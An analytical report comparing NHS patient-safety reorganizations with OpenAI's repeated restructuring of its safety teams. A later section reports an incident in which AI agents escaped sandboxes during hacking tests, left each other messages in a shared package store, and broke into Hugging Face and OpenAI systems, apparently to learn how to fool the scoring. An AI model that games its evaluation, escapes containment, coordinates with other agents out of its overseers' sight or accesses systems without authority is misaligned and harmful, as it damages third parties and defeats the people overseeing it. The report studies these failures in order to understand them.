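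They did not stay together long after the Care Quality Commission took over in April 2009. The new commission had to combine three workforces and register thousands of hospitals and care homes under a new law, with less money than its predecessors had in total. The National Audit Office reported in 2011 that inspections had fallen sharply while staff worked on registration.

Amanda Pollard, one of the commission's inspectors, told the Francis inquiry that the 2009 change had also dispersed expertise. She said it had broken up a specialist team that checked infection control in hospitals and given inspectors mixed caseloads, which could include services they knew little about. Pollard was an open critic of her employer, but Francis recommended that the commission train a specialist group of hospital inspectors, which suggests he saw some merit in her criticism. Individual cases suffered as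 well. The regional director who was worried about Morecambe Bay retired within months of the changeover, and his successor was left with a falsely reassuring picture.

Francis was open to reorganizing safety bodies, and asked ministers to consider giving the commission some of the powers of Monitor, the separate regulator of foundation trusts. He wanted any such merger to be planned thoroughly and carried out in steps, and not to become an excuse to cut resources. He also thought it vital to keep both bodies' corporate memory.

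The National Patient Safety Agency's work has moved even more often. The agency collected incident reports from across the NHS and looked for patterns in them. After 2012 this work went to NHS England, then in 2016 to NHS Improvement, which supervised hospital trusts, and then back to NHS England when the two merged. The Health Bill would transfer NHS England's patient-safety duties to the health secretary, according to a fact sheet the health department published in May 2026, soon after the Bill reached the UK Parliament. That would be the fourth move since 2012, and the analysts who once worked for a separate agency would then work for the minister who is also responsible for hospitals' budgets and waiting times.

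Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, represents patients on the safety of medicines and medical devices. She had worked in a primary care trust during an earlier reorganization, and in March 2025 she told the Health and Social Care Committee that there was always a risk of losing institutional memory and distracting people. Her small office had several projects under way with NHS England, including work on surgical mesh and on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn babies. She planned to find out which policy team would take over each project after the transfer.

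### A separate investigator

Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, set up the first national investigator in 2017 because he wanted the NHS to learn from accidents as aviation does. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch works out why an aircraft crashed and leaves the regulation of airlines to a different body. The health investigators were first based in the NHS Trust Development Authority, which supervised hospital trusts. In 2019 a minister told Parliament that this arrangement lacked independence and the necessary powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Service Safety Investigations Bill*. The argument for creating HSSIB was therefore that an investigator should not belong to an organization that manages or oversees hospitals.

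HSSIB opened in October 2023 and has about 50 staff. It studies risks that recur across the NHS and does not assign blame or name the people and hospitals involved. The law restricts disclosure of what witnesses tell its investigators, a protection called "safe space". Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told the Health and Social Care Committee in May 2026 that she could still release material that pointed to a crime or a significant breach of regulations, though she set a very high bar for doing so.

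### The Dash review's case for a merger

In 2024 the government asked Penny Dash, a doctor who now chairs NHS England, to review the organizations responsible for patient safety. Her review, published in July 2025, recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, and ministers agreed.

Dash told the committee that 150 to 160 bodies had some role in the quality of care. Carl Macrae, a professor of organizational behaviour at the University of Nottingham, had earlier counted 126. Dash found that clinicians spent too much time answering overlapping requests, and that investigations produced many recommendations but few tangible improvements.

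Dash also saw an advantage in putting investigators and inspectors together. Inspectors visit hospitals, GP practices and care homes every day, so they could notice a recurring problem, such as surgeons leaving swabs inside patients, and ask the investigators to study it in depth. She thought HSSIB was choosing subjects that were too broad. Her example was its report on corridor care (treating patients in hospital corridors), a problem NHS leaders already knew about and were trying to reduce.

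Karin Smyth, the minister in charge of the Bill in committee, said that isolation had made HSSIB less effective, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). The department argued that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator.

This merger would have done little to reduce the overcrowding, though the problem is real. It would have removed one of at least 150 bodies. Ministers also promised to keep the investigators as a separate unit with the same powers, so hospitals would still have dealt with inspectors and investigators separately. In a July debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, MPs were asked why a transfer was worth paying for if the investigations were to continue unaffected.

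HSSIB also made few of the recommendations. Benneyworth said its investigations had produced 37 between its launch and the end of March 2026, all of them to national organizations. Public inquiries had made about 1,400 over 30 years, according to figures Hunt quoted from the Dash review. Benneyworth saw no evidence of confusion between HSSIB's role and the commission's, and said the commission already told HSSIB about emerging risks. But Gregory Stafford, a Conservative MP who opposed the merger, told the Bill committee that the commission had acknowledged some lack of clarity about who did what in its written evidence.

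Dash had a better point about results, and Hunt partly agreed. He called some of the investigators' early reports "a bit woolly" and said that hospitals often did very little about recommendations. Benneyworth replied that one recommendation, on tears in the aorta, was saving 300 lives a year, although she did not explain the calculation. Hunt proposed requiring the National Quality Board, where the leaders of the main health bodies meet, to decide within six months whether the NHS would adopt each recommendation, who would carry it out and by when. This would address the neglect of recommendations without moving the investigator.

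### Confidential testimony inside a regulator

Hunt, who chairs an all-party group of MPs and peers on patient safety, said the group unanimously opposed the merger, mainly for a legal reason. If a midwife told Care Quality Commission investigators in confidence that her unit had skipped a required check, the commission would hold evidence of a breach of its own regulations and might have a legal duty to use it. Hunt feared that the commission's regulatory staff could end up going to the High Court to get information from their own colleagues.

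A similar dispute between separate bodies reached the High Court after an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people. The police asked for evidence that witnesses had given to air accident investigators. Macrae told MPs that the court refused because disclosure would discourage people from talking to investigators in future. The police and the investigators each had their own leaders and lawyers, whereas in a merged commission the same board would have been responsible for both sides.

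According to Dash, the commission supported the move while she was writing her review. By 2026 it had doubts. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the commission had warned MPs about a conflict of interest between the investigators and the regulators, and had asked for legal certainty in the Bill.

Parliament could have provided most of that certainty. The Bill already barred investigators from sharing protected material with the commission's other staff unless a legal exception applied. Parliament could have added that this ban overrode any duty on the commission to act on what it knew, and spelled out when the exceptions applied.

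The law could also have kept the two functions under separate management. Benneyworth pointed out that a single board would be responsible for information its members were not allowed to see. Healthwatch England, the patient-feedback body, already sat within the commission with its own board and identity, and she thought others could learn from that arrangement. The Liberal Democrats proposed an operationally independent committee to oversee the investigators, with most members from outside the commission. Caroline Johnson, speaking for the Conservatives, doubted that any such committee could be independent in practice.

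HSSIB publicly asked for safeguards but did not reject the merger outright. When the government announced the Bill, HSSIB (2026) said its focus was on keeping investigations separate from regulation. Macrae went further and found it very hard to imagine any wording that would make the merger work, because the two bodies did fundamentally different jobs.

### Whether staff would still speak

Even a perfectly drafted prohibition would work only if frightened staff trusted it. Hunt gave the example of a surgeon whose patient has died. At present the surgeon can tell HSSIB that he was tired that morning and may have made a mistake, and investigators can use this to work out how to keep tired surgeons from operating. If the investigators worked for the regulator, he might fear that the hospital would get into trouble and fire him, and he probably wouldn't check the relevant schedule of the Act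 before deciding what to say.

Benneyworth said that staff often told her investigators things they would not tell a regulator. She thought that even an email from a Care Quality Commission address would change the conversation. At a later hearing, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, she said that HSSIB was still building trust after nearly three years, and that hospitals around the country now invited its investigators in.

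This objection concerns defensive silence, and ministers could not have answered it by amending the Bill. As Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, told the Commons, "The perception of independence cannot be legislated for". Staff might come to trust a legal prohibition after seeing the commission obey it for several years. Until then, investigators would get less candid evidence, and one well-publicized leak could undo any trust that had built up.

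It is hard to say how many people would have stopped talking. No survey cited in these hearings measured whether NHS staff would speak to an investigator inside the commission, and HSSIB's leaders had an obvious interest in keeping their organization separate. Duncan Burton, England's chief nursing officer, also reasonably argued that hospitals should aim for a culture in which staff can speak honestly without needing a national safe space.

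The one partial precedent is the earlier branch's maternity investigation programme, which moved to the Care Quality Commission when HSSIB replaced the branch in 2023. The department named the Commission as the programme's host in a letter on Parliament's committees website. The programme shows that a regulator can house investigators, but it is weak evidence on whether witnesses would stay candid, because it examines individual cases for the families concerned, while HSSIB looks for risks across the whole system and does not name hospitals.

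### Investigating the parent organization

HSSIB can investigate hospitals and the bodies that oversee them, including the Care Quality Commission. Macrae told MPs that the commission's staff could also use the safe space to report gaps in how the commission managed risks. After a merger of the two bodies, they would have been reporting those gaps to colleagues.

Benneyworth told the Bill committee that a directorate inside the commission would find it very difficult to comment on how the commission managed safety. Helen Morgan, the Liberal Democrats' health spokesperson, later said in the same committee that the commission had given the Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust a good rating while its maternity care was failing. She said it was hard to imagine one part of the commission announcing that another part had got this wrong.

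Stafford asked Dash what would happen if the commission itself were the problem, and Dash compared this to a problem at any other body, such as the regulators of doctors or nurses. But the investigators would have worked for the commission, not for those other bodies, and would have depended on it for their budget, offices and probably their next promotion. AI labs create the same difficulty when they put safety teams under research leaders, as OpenAI has done.

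Legislation could have reduced this dependence by guaranteeing the investigators a budget, the right to choose their subjects and the right to publish criticism of the commission. But parts of the Bill would have limited their independence. Smyth said that the commission would decide what to investigate, although the health secretary could order particular investigations. Johnson, however, quoted the government's impact assessment, in which ministers were expected to direct the "vast majority" of investigations. The National Quality Board, which includes the leaders of the commission and NHS England, would also have given the investigators direction, so the bodies most likely to face criticism would have had a say in what was investigated.

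A legal guarantee could not make an investigator want to embarrass the chief executive who sets her pay. Some investigators would do it anyway, but others would choose a safer subject, and nobody outside the commission would know which investigations were never started.

### Waiting for a merger that ministers then dropped

The commission was poorly prepared to absorb anyone. At the time of the May hearing, it had no permanent chair or chief executive. Ministers promised to delay the transfer until the commission had improved, but Benneyworth said she had asked several times how they would judge this and had received no answer. Dash thought the commission could be ready about a year after appointing permanent leaders, while Hunt thought it was several years away.

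The delay would have kept HSSIB out of a struggling organization, but it would also have left its staff not knowing when HSSIB would be abolished. This kind of uncertainty was the strongest predictor of change fatigue in the survey of bank staff. Benneyworth said that HSSIB had only recently overcome well-documented problems with its own culture, and she worried about how joining the commission would affect morale.

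The transfer was still in the Bill when it went to the Lords in September. After opposition there, ministers told peers on 21 October 2026 that they would drop the transfer, according to an HSJ story summarized alongside Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026). The charity's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) lists objections that include the conflict of interest and the doubt that staff would keep trusting the safe space, even with the legal protections in place.

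The department's updated fact sheet on the Bill confirms that the merger has been dropped, so HSSIB will remain a separate body unless peers or MPs bring the merger back. For about 15 of its first 36 months, HSSIB expected to be abolished.

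## Who is responsible for a risk after an AI lab reorganizes

Ministers publicly defended the HSSIB merger for more than a year before they dropped it. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive and announced the change in a memo to staff. Outsiders know the details because a reporter saw the memo.

OpenAI's safety systems teams train its models to behave safely, test them and build safeguards around them. Its Preparedness team assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and OpenAI considers the team's findings when deciding what to release. OpenAI has reorganized this work often and reporters have followed the changes closely, making it the best-documented case for studying whether a lab's staff still know who is responsible for each risk after a reorganization.

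### The changes since 2024

The table covers the main changes that were public by December 2026. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Previous head | New head | Where the duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed the Superalignment team | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | None | Other research teams |
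| July 2024 | Replaced the head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Stayed with the team |
| October 2024 | Closed the AGI Readiness team | Miles Brundage | None | Other departments |
| Late 2024 | Replaced the head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Johannes Heidecke | Stayed with the teams |
| Spring 2025 | Left Preparedness without a head | Candela | None | Several teams, with a Safety Advisory Group under Sandhini Agarwal deciding on safeguards |
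| February 2026 | Closed the Mission Alignment team | Joshua Achiam | None | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Hired a head of Preparedness | None | Dylan Scandinaro | Preparedness had its own head again |
| March 2026 (reported) | Ended the chief executive's direct oversight of safety | Sam Altman | Mark Chen | The chief research officer |
| July 2026 | Put the safety teams under a research executive | Heidecke | Saachi Jain (interim), reporting to Mia Glaese | Stayed with the teams |
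| By mid-August 2026 | Left Preparedness without a head again | Scandinaro | None | Leads for separate risks, who report to Jain |

OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to keep AI safe once it is smarter than people. After the team's two leaders quit in May 2024, OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research arm, The Information reported. Within weeks, Altman said he would lead a new safety group himself (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The group was the board's Safety and Security Committee, and by September he was no longer on it. The AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, broke up when Brundage resigned that October. Other departments absorbed it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

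The end of Mission Alignment is also well established. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news, and OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that the members had moved to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). It is less clear that this left any risk with nobody responsible for it. Platformer describes a team of seven that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek quotes a company description that sounds more like technical safety work, keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If Platformer's description is closer to the team's actual work, the team's end matters much less than Superalignment's.

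The March 2026 entry has the weakest support. It comes from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a post on a minor website that relays a report in The Information.

Several entries record a new head for an existing team, which is not a reorganization unless the reporting lines change too. But frequent changes of leader can also damage corporate memory, as they seem to have done at Maidstone. OpenAI's Preparedness team has had many such changes. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* covered the first. None of the team's three heads lasted a year, and it had no head for about ten months between Candela and Scandinaro. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted the vacancy in December 2025, when OpenAI advertised the job at a salary of $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025).

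The board's safety committee also lost people quickly. OpenAI named five senior technical staff to it in May 2024, including Mądry and Weng. Obsolete found that only two of the five were still in the same or similar roles 11 months later.

Safety systems had steadier leadership. Heidecke ran it for more than a year and a half, and his work included Preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). At least one senior person therefore knew Preparedness's tests well while it had no head. Heidecke left the same summer that Scandinaro's post lapsed.

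### July and August 2026

In the second week of July, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, and Chen sent staff his memo, which Wired reporter Zeff saw. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams before, would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Achiam had told colleagues a few days earlier that he was leaving too.

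Sandhini Agarwal left that month too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that decides which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI said that year that the group's leaders would rotate annually, so she had probably handed over the chair by the time she left. The company's 2025 rules for the group did not name its members, and outsiders could not check whether she had.

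*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Engadget) mentioned that the head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year, was still on staff.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (models that help build better models), all reporting to Jain. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety", omitting the word "interim".

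News outlets handled the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for its earlier version and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* but kept the original article below it, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

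In both accounts, senior staff in different parts of the company are responsible for different dangers. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still make up a Preparedness team, which may depend on what counts as a team. OpenAI may have ended the team if a team must have its own head and meetings, but it still exists if a team is everyone who does a certain kind of work.

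In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. The August 2026 arrangement resembles that one. In between, OpenAI hired a dedicated head of Preparedness, who stayed in the role for about six months. Even by OpenAI's account, the company no longer has a head of Preparedness. Jain oversees all the leads, but she also runs the rest of safety.

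In August, Axios, citing Wired, wrote that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". In September, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board oversees the company, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee.

### Whether each risk still has an owner

The reporting line is clear on paper. An employee who worries that a model can provide too much information about pathogens can go to the biological and chemical lead. That lead reports to Jain, who was reporting to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Responsibility was less clear at Stafford in 2006. Even in hindsight, witnesses could not agree on whose job it had been to monitor hospitals. The leads also seem to have been in place when the post above them disappeared. In the London mergers, the mental health trust's local services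 suffered least for much the same reason.

The arrangement is weaker for dangers that span more than one lead's area. Suppose a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI would add safeguards, both for biology and for hacking. Each lead reports an acceptable result. But somebody could use the model to break into a laboratory's computers, steal an unpublished method and have the model explain it. Neither lead was testing for that combination, and each could reasonably assume that the other would report it. Somebody has to read both sets of results together to look for such combinations. Constantin's main objection is that no single team now has an overall view of the risks.

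Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both do this, so some people can see everything. But a head of Preparedness with no other job could spend a week on an odd pair of results. A head of safety responsible for every model in use would have less time and attention for the same pair, because it is one item among dozens and both scores passed.

The other weak point is a risk that nobody lists. When Altman advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025, one of the two harms he mentioned was damage to users' mental health. Gizmodo reported that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, had left that autumn. The head of Preparedness post has since lapsed, and mental health is not among the areas listed in OpenAI's August statement.

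Another team is very probably responsible for this risk. The spokesperson was answering a question about catastrophic risks, and a one-sentence answer to a reporter would not list every team's responsibilities. Still, responsibilities are often lost when a specialist leaves, the duty passes to a new post as one item in a long job description, and that post then disappears. Anyone checking whether OpenAI has lost track of a risk could start by asking who took over this one.

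### The case for putting safety inside research

Chen explained the July merger in the memo by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work needed to play an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

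A separate safety team that receives a nearly finished model can approve it, delay it or ask for an added filter. If the same people work alongside the researchers training the model, they can ask for different training data months earlier, when changes are easier to make and nobody has announced a launch date. A late check accomplishes less as the interval between models shrinks, because the next model is already in training.

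Separation can also make a team easy to ignore. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that it might have been a mistake to separate Superalignment from the rest of research, partly because this could set the two sides against each other. The team's history offers some support, since Superalignment had a famous co-founder at its head but never received the computing power that OpenAI had promised and its experiments depended on, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete.

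OpenAI defended the August arrangement in similar terms. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the company described it as building safety deeper into development, not as a retreat. But OpenAI also gave a different reason, calling the arrangement part of "streamlining" before the company goes public. At the time, Altman was telling employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Closer integration could justify spreading Preparedness staff among the research teams, but it doesn't explain why nobody should have the job of combining their findings.

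### The case against

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary from July 2026, objects to the reporting line more than to the departures. It notes that the safety teams answer to Glaese, who answers to Chen, the chief research officer. This might matter because, as Chen's own memo shows, he was under pressure to train and release models faster, and the people who might have to tell him to slow down now worked two levels below him.

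A test might give a worrying result a week before a launch, and the safety researcher who ran it might want another month. If safety has its own executive, the disagreement goes to the chief executive as a dispute between two departments. If it doesn't, the vice president responsible for both safety and research may settle it before anybody above her hears about it. Glaese led alignment before she took over safety, so she knows the subject and may well decide correctly, but she would be weighing the researcher's request against her own department's deadline. HSSIB's defenders feared a similar conflict if investigators had to criticize the commission that employed them.

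It is unclear how much the July change added to this problem. If the report about March is right, the safety teams were already under Chen, and the July change only put Glaese between them and Chen. The bigger loss of independence would then have happened in March, when it got much less attention.

The Safety and Security Committee is outside this hierarchy. Its remit covers safety across all of OpenAI, including the business. Under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, it is better placed to disagree with management than when Altman sat on it. But directors still rely on staff to tell them what is wrong. Nobody told the board of the West Midlands health authority about the damning review of children's services at Stafford.

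I find the argument for integration persuasive for people who make models safer, such as those who design training or build filters. They need to work closely with the models, and it matters little whose budget funds them. I find it much less persuasive for people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release. They also benefit from early access, but OpenAI could give them that without putting them under the executive whose launch they might delay. Preparedness both designed safeguards and assessed dangers. Splitting it by subject kept the experts close to the models but weakened the overall judgment of whether a model was safe to release.

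### Confusion inside the company

Most of the confusion on record is among outsiders. Gizmodo's writer admitted that a timeline of OpenAI's safety leaders might be missing some details, and guessed that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor. Two news sites had to amend their stories within about a day of publication. Constantin noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of preparedness work. This makes it harder to hold the company to account, and an outside researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may not know whom to call. But a company can have a clear chart of responsibilities without publishing it.

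Gizmodo also suggested a generous explanation for the turnover. The industry is young, and the points at which a model needs checking may keep changing as OpenAI learns how to build its products, so a sensible procedure could become a bottleneck within a year. Gizmodo saw no direct evidence for a worse explanation of Heidecke's departure, such as a plan to cut safety checks and ship products faster.

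There is little comparable evidence from other labs. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported resignations among safety staff at Anthropic in February 2026, but we can't tell from the resignations who took over the work.

Showing that staff themselves are confused would require the kind of material the Francis inquiry had, such as handover notes or testimony from people on both sides of a transfer. A simple survey of staff on who is responsible for each risk would also help. No such material is public for OpenAI, but there are three pieces of evidence from inside the company.

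The most direct evidence comes from a former employee who wrote to Obsolete in 2025. This person said safety procedures were so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it or who was working on it. That is almost exactly the confusion the hazard claim predicts, but it is one anonymous person's recollection from before the changes of 2026. The complaint was also about secrecy between teams, which can be just as bad in a company that never reorganizes. A second former employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, moving him in July 2024 did more harm to safety work than the change on the organization chart would suggest.

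Chen's memo is better evidence in one respect, because he had every reason to present the company as well organized and still told his staff that coordinating safety work had never been harder. He attributed this to faster training and shorter release cycles, and he presented reorganization as the solution, as leaders who order one usually do. He may be right about the cause, but repeated reorganization may also have made coordination harder, and the memo doesn't contain enough evidence to separate the two effects.

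*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. In it, OpenAI disclosed that one internal team had noticed agents misbehaving in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what that team had seen. OpenAI does not blame a reorganization, and the July merger can hardly be the cause, because the warning had already been missed when Chen's memo became public. The earlier changes might have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did.

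OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The company will have to revise any rules that assign duties to particular teams each time it reorganizes those teams.

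## Whether safety reviews stall and oversight staff lose heart at AI labs

Rules about who can stop a test are useful only if staff do safety reviews properly and are still willing to object, and reorganization could undermine both. The health bodies that reorganized mostly fell behind, as London's merged trusts did with their plans. If an AI lab fell behind in the same way, safety reviews would stall while staff waited for a new boss to approve the tests or for someone to replace the person who ran them.

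A stalled review should delay the model it covers, which costs the lab money but endangers nobody unless the lab releases the model anyway. A rushed review is more dangerous because the lab has a finished report and may not realize how much the testers missed. Most of the public evidence from AI labs is about rushed reviews.

### Shorter testing and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with months previously. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is plausible for routine checks, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

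Labs also published some safety reports late or not at all that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not among its most advanced. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its safety documentation about three weeks later.

OpenAI had reorganized the autumn before its testing times made the news, closing its AGI Readiness team and changing its head of safety systems. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the testing times on pressure to stay ahead of competitors, and Google, which faced the same pressure, was late too.

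Competition also leads to reorganizations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT. Dataconomy, a technology news site, describes a broader reorganization in which OpenAI wound down several projects unrelated to language models. If a rival's success prompts a lab both to reorganize its teams and to cut testing time, short tests will tend to follow reorganizations even if the reorganizations have no effect on testing. Chen's reasons for the July 2026 merger suggest that shorter cycles sometimes come before the reorganization.

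A fairer test would compare two launches at the same lab under similar commercial pressure, one soon after a reorganization and one long after. Nobody has published such a comparison. The Financial Times had eight sources, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, but almost the only evidence that reorganization was the reason is that it came first.

### The Hugging Face break-in

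In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents left one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents had mistakenly been given exercises that nobody could complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly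 to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The table sets the main events beside that year's reorganizations. The dates of the break-in come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

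| Date (2026) | The break-in | OpenAI's organization |
|---|---|---|
| February | | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment and hires a head of Preparedness |
| By early April | | Safety reportedly moves under Chen, and security under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees them using a message board | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | |
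| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software store, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board | |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shares them | News breaks that safety teams now report to a research executive |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
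| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to Hugging Face and stops the tests | |
| End of July | | The Preparedness team reportedly closes, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI reportedly ended its Preparedness team more than a week after it had stopped the tests, so that change cannot have caused the break-in. The merger happened in July, so it cannot explain the warnings missed in May and June.

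The merger could still have distracted people in the week when OpenAI restarted the tests. Staff opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July, rebuilt the software store overnight and resumed testing on 7 July. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents found others and were back on the public internet by 00:06 on 8 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, also criticizes OpenAI for continuing to train models that had already learned to use the message board. The review was rushed, but no public evidence connects the decision to restart with the merger.

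The spring change may better explain why the May sighting never reached the leaders who handled the July incident. If Intelligibberish relayed The Information's story correctly, OpenAI had put safety and security under different executives by early April. A researcher who saw agents misbehaving and an engineer who found a damaged server might then have had no shared boss below the chief executive.

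The alert of 27 June counts against this explanation. The staff who investigated it worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board, yet eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed. The news had apparently not reached them from the on-call responders, even though the two groups would be close on any organization chart and there was no known reorganization between the two dates.

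OpenAI's competitors had similar incidents. After the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic traced several of its cases to a misconfiguration that had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

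The labs have different structures and histories of reorganization, but all of them test powerful agents in sandboxes that turn out to be insecure. That shared practice explains the incidents better than any one company's structure does. The comparison is rough, because nobody has counted how often each lab reorganized and OpenAI's incident was unusually large.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, offered another explanation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

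These are allegations by a party seeking penalties, and no court has ruled on them. Culture can also be blamed too easily, because it fits almost any failure. But the restart of 7 July is the kind of decision Bonta describes. Francis also gave culture more weight than structure in explaining why the West Midlands authority missed the problems at Stafford.

Neither METR nor OpenAI set out to study the effects of reorganization. METR's remit excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and covered only events from 26 June onward, so it left out the May sighting. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full account of what led to the attack is in OpenAI's report. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who must respond, which suggests that responsibility had been unclear. Reorganization may have contributed to that, but the dates and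 the incidents at other labs make it unlikely to be the main cause.

### Deliberate delays

OpenAI itself stopped its safety tests after the break-in. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. It later halted all training and use of the research model most involved in the attack, and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to restart. It also postponed the release of its next model, Astra. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

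Leaving these tests unfinished was the safer choice. Using the number of unfinished evaluations at AI labs to measure damage from reorganization would therefore treat some of the labs' most cautious decisions as damage.

The more worrying stalls are harder to see. In the London mergers, routine care continued while projects without a deadline slipped. At a lab, a review tied to a launch date is like routine care because somebody will finish it, well or badly. Investigating an odd observation from a training run has no deadline, and neither does redesigning a sandbox that has worked so far. If a reorganization delayed such work by three months, outsiders would see no missed deadline. Following up on what the internal team saw in May seems to be work of this kind, but nobody has shown that a reorganization was why it went no further.

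### What departing safety staff said

Staff who have lost heart may resign, and several who left OpenAI explained why in public. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he quit in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026). Miles Brundage, who left that October, wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left in late 2024, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him.

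Leike complained about priorities, Brundage mostly about independence, and Adler about the whole industry. None of them blamed repeated reorganization. OpenAI closed the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders resigned, so any loss of heart in those cases came before the reorganization.

In 2026, by contrast, the departures came after the reorganizations. Joshua Achiam left in July, five months after OpenAI closed his Mission Alignment team and made him "chief futurist". *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke's departure followed the merger of safety into research. The reorganizations could have prompted both men to leave, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

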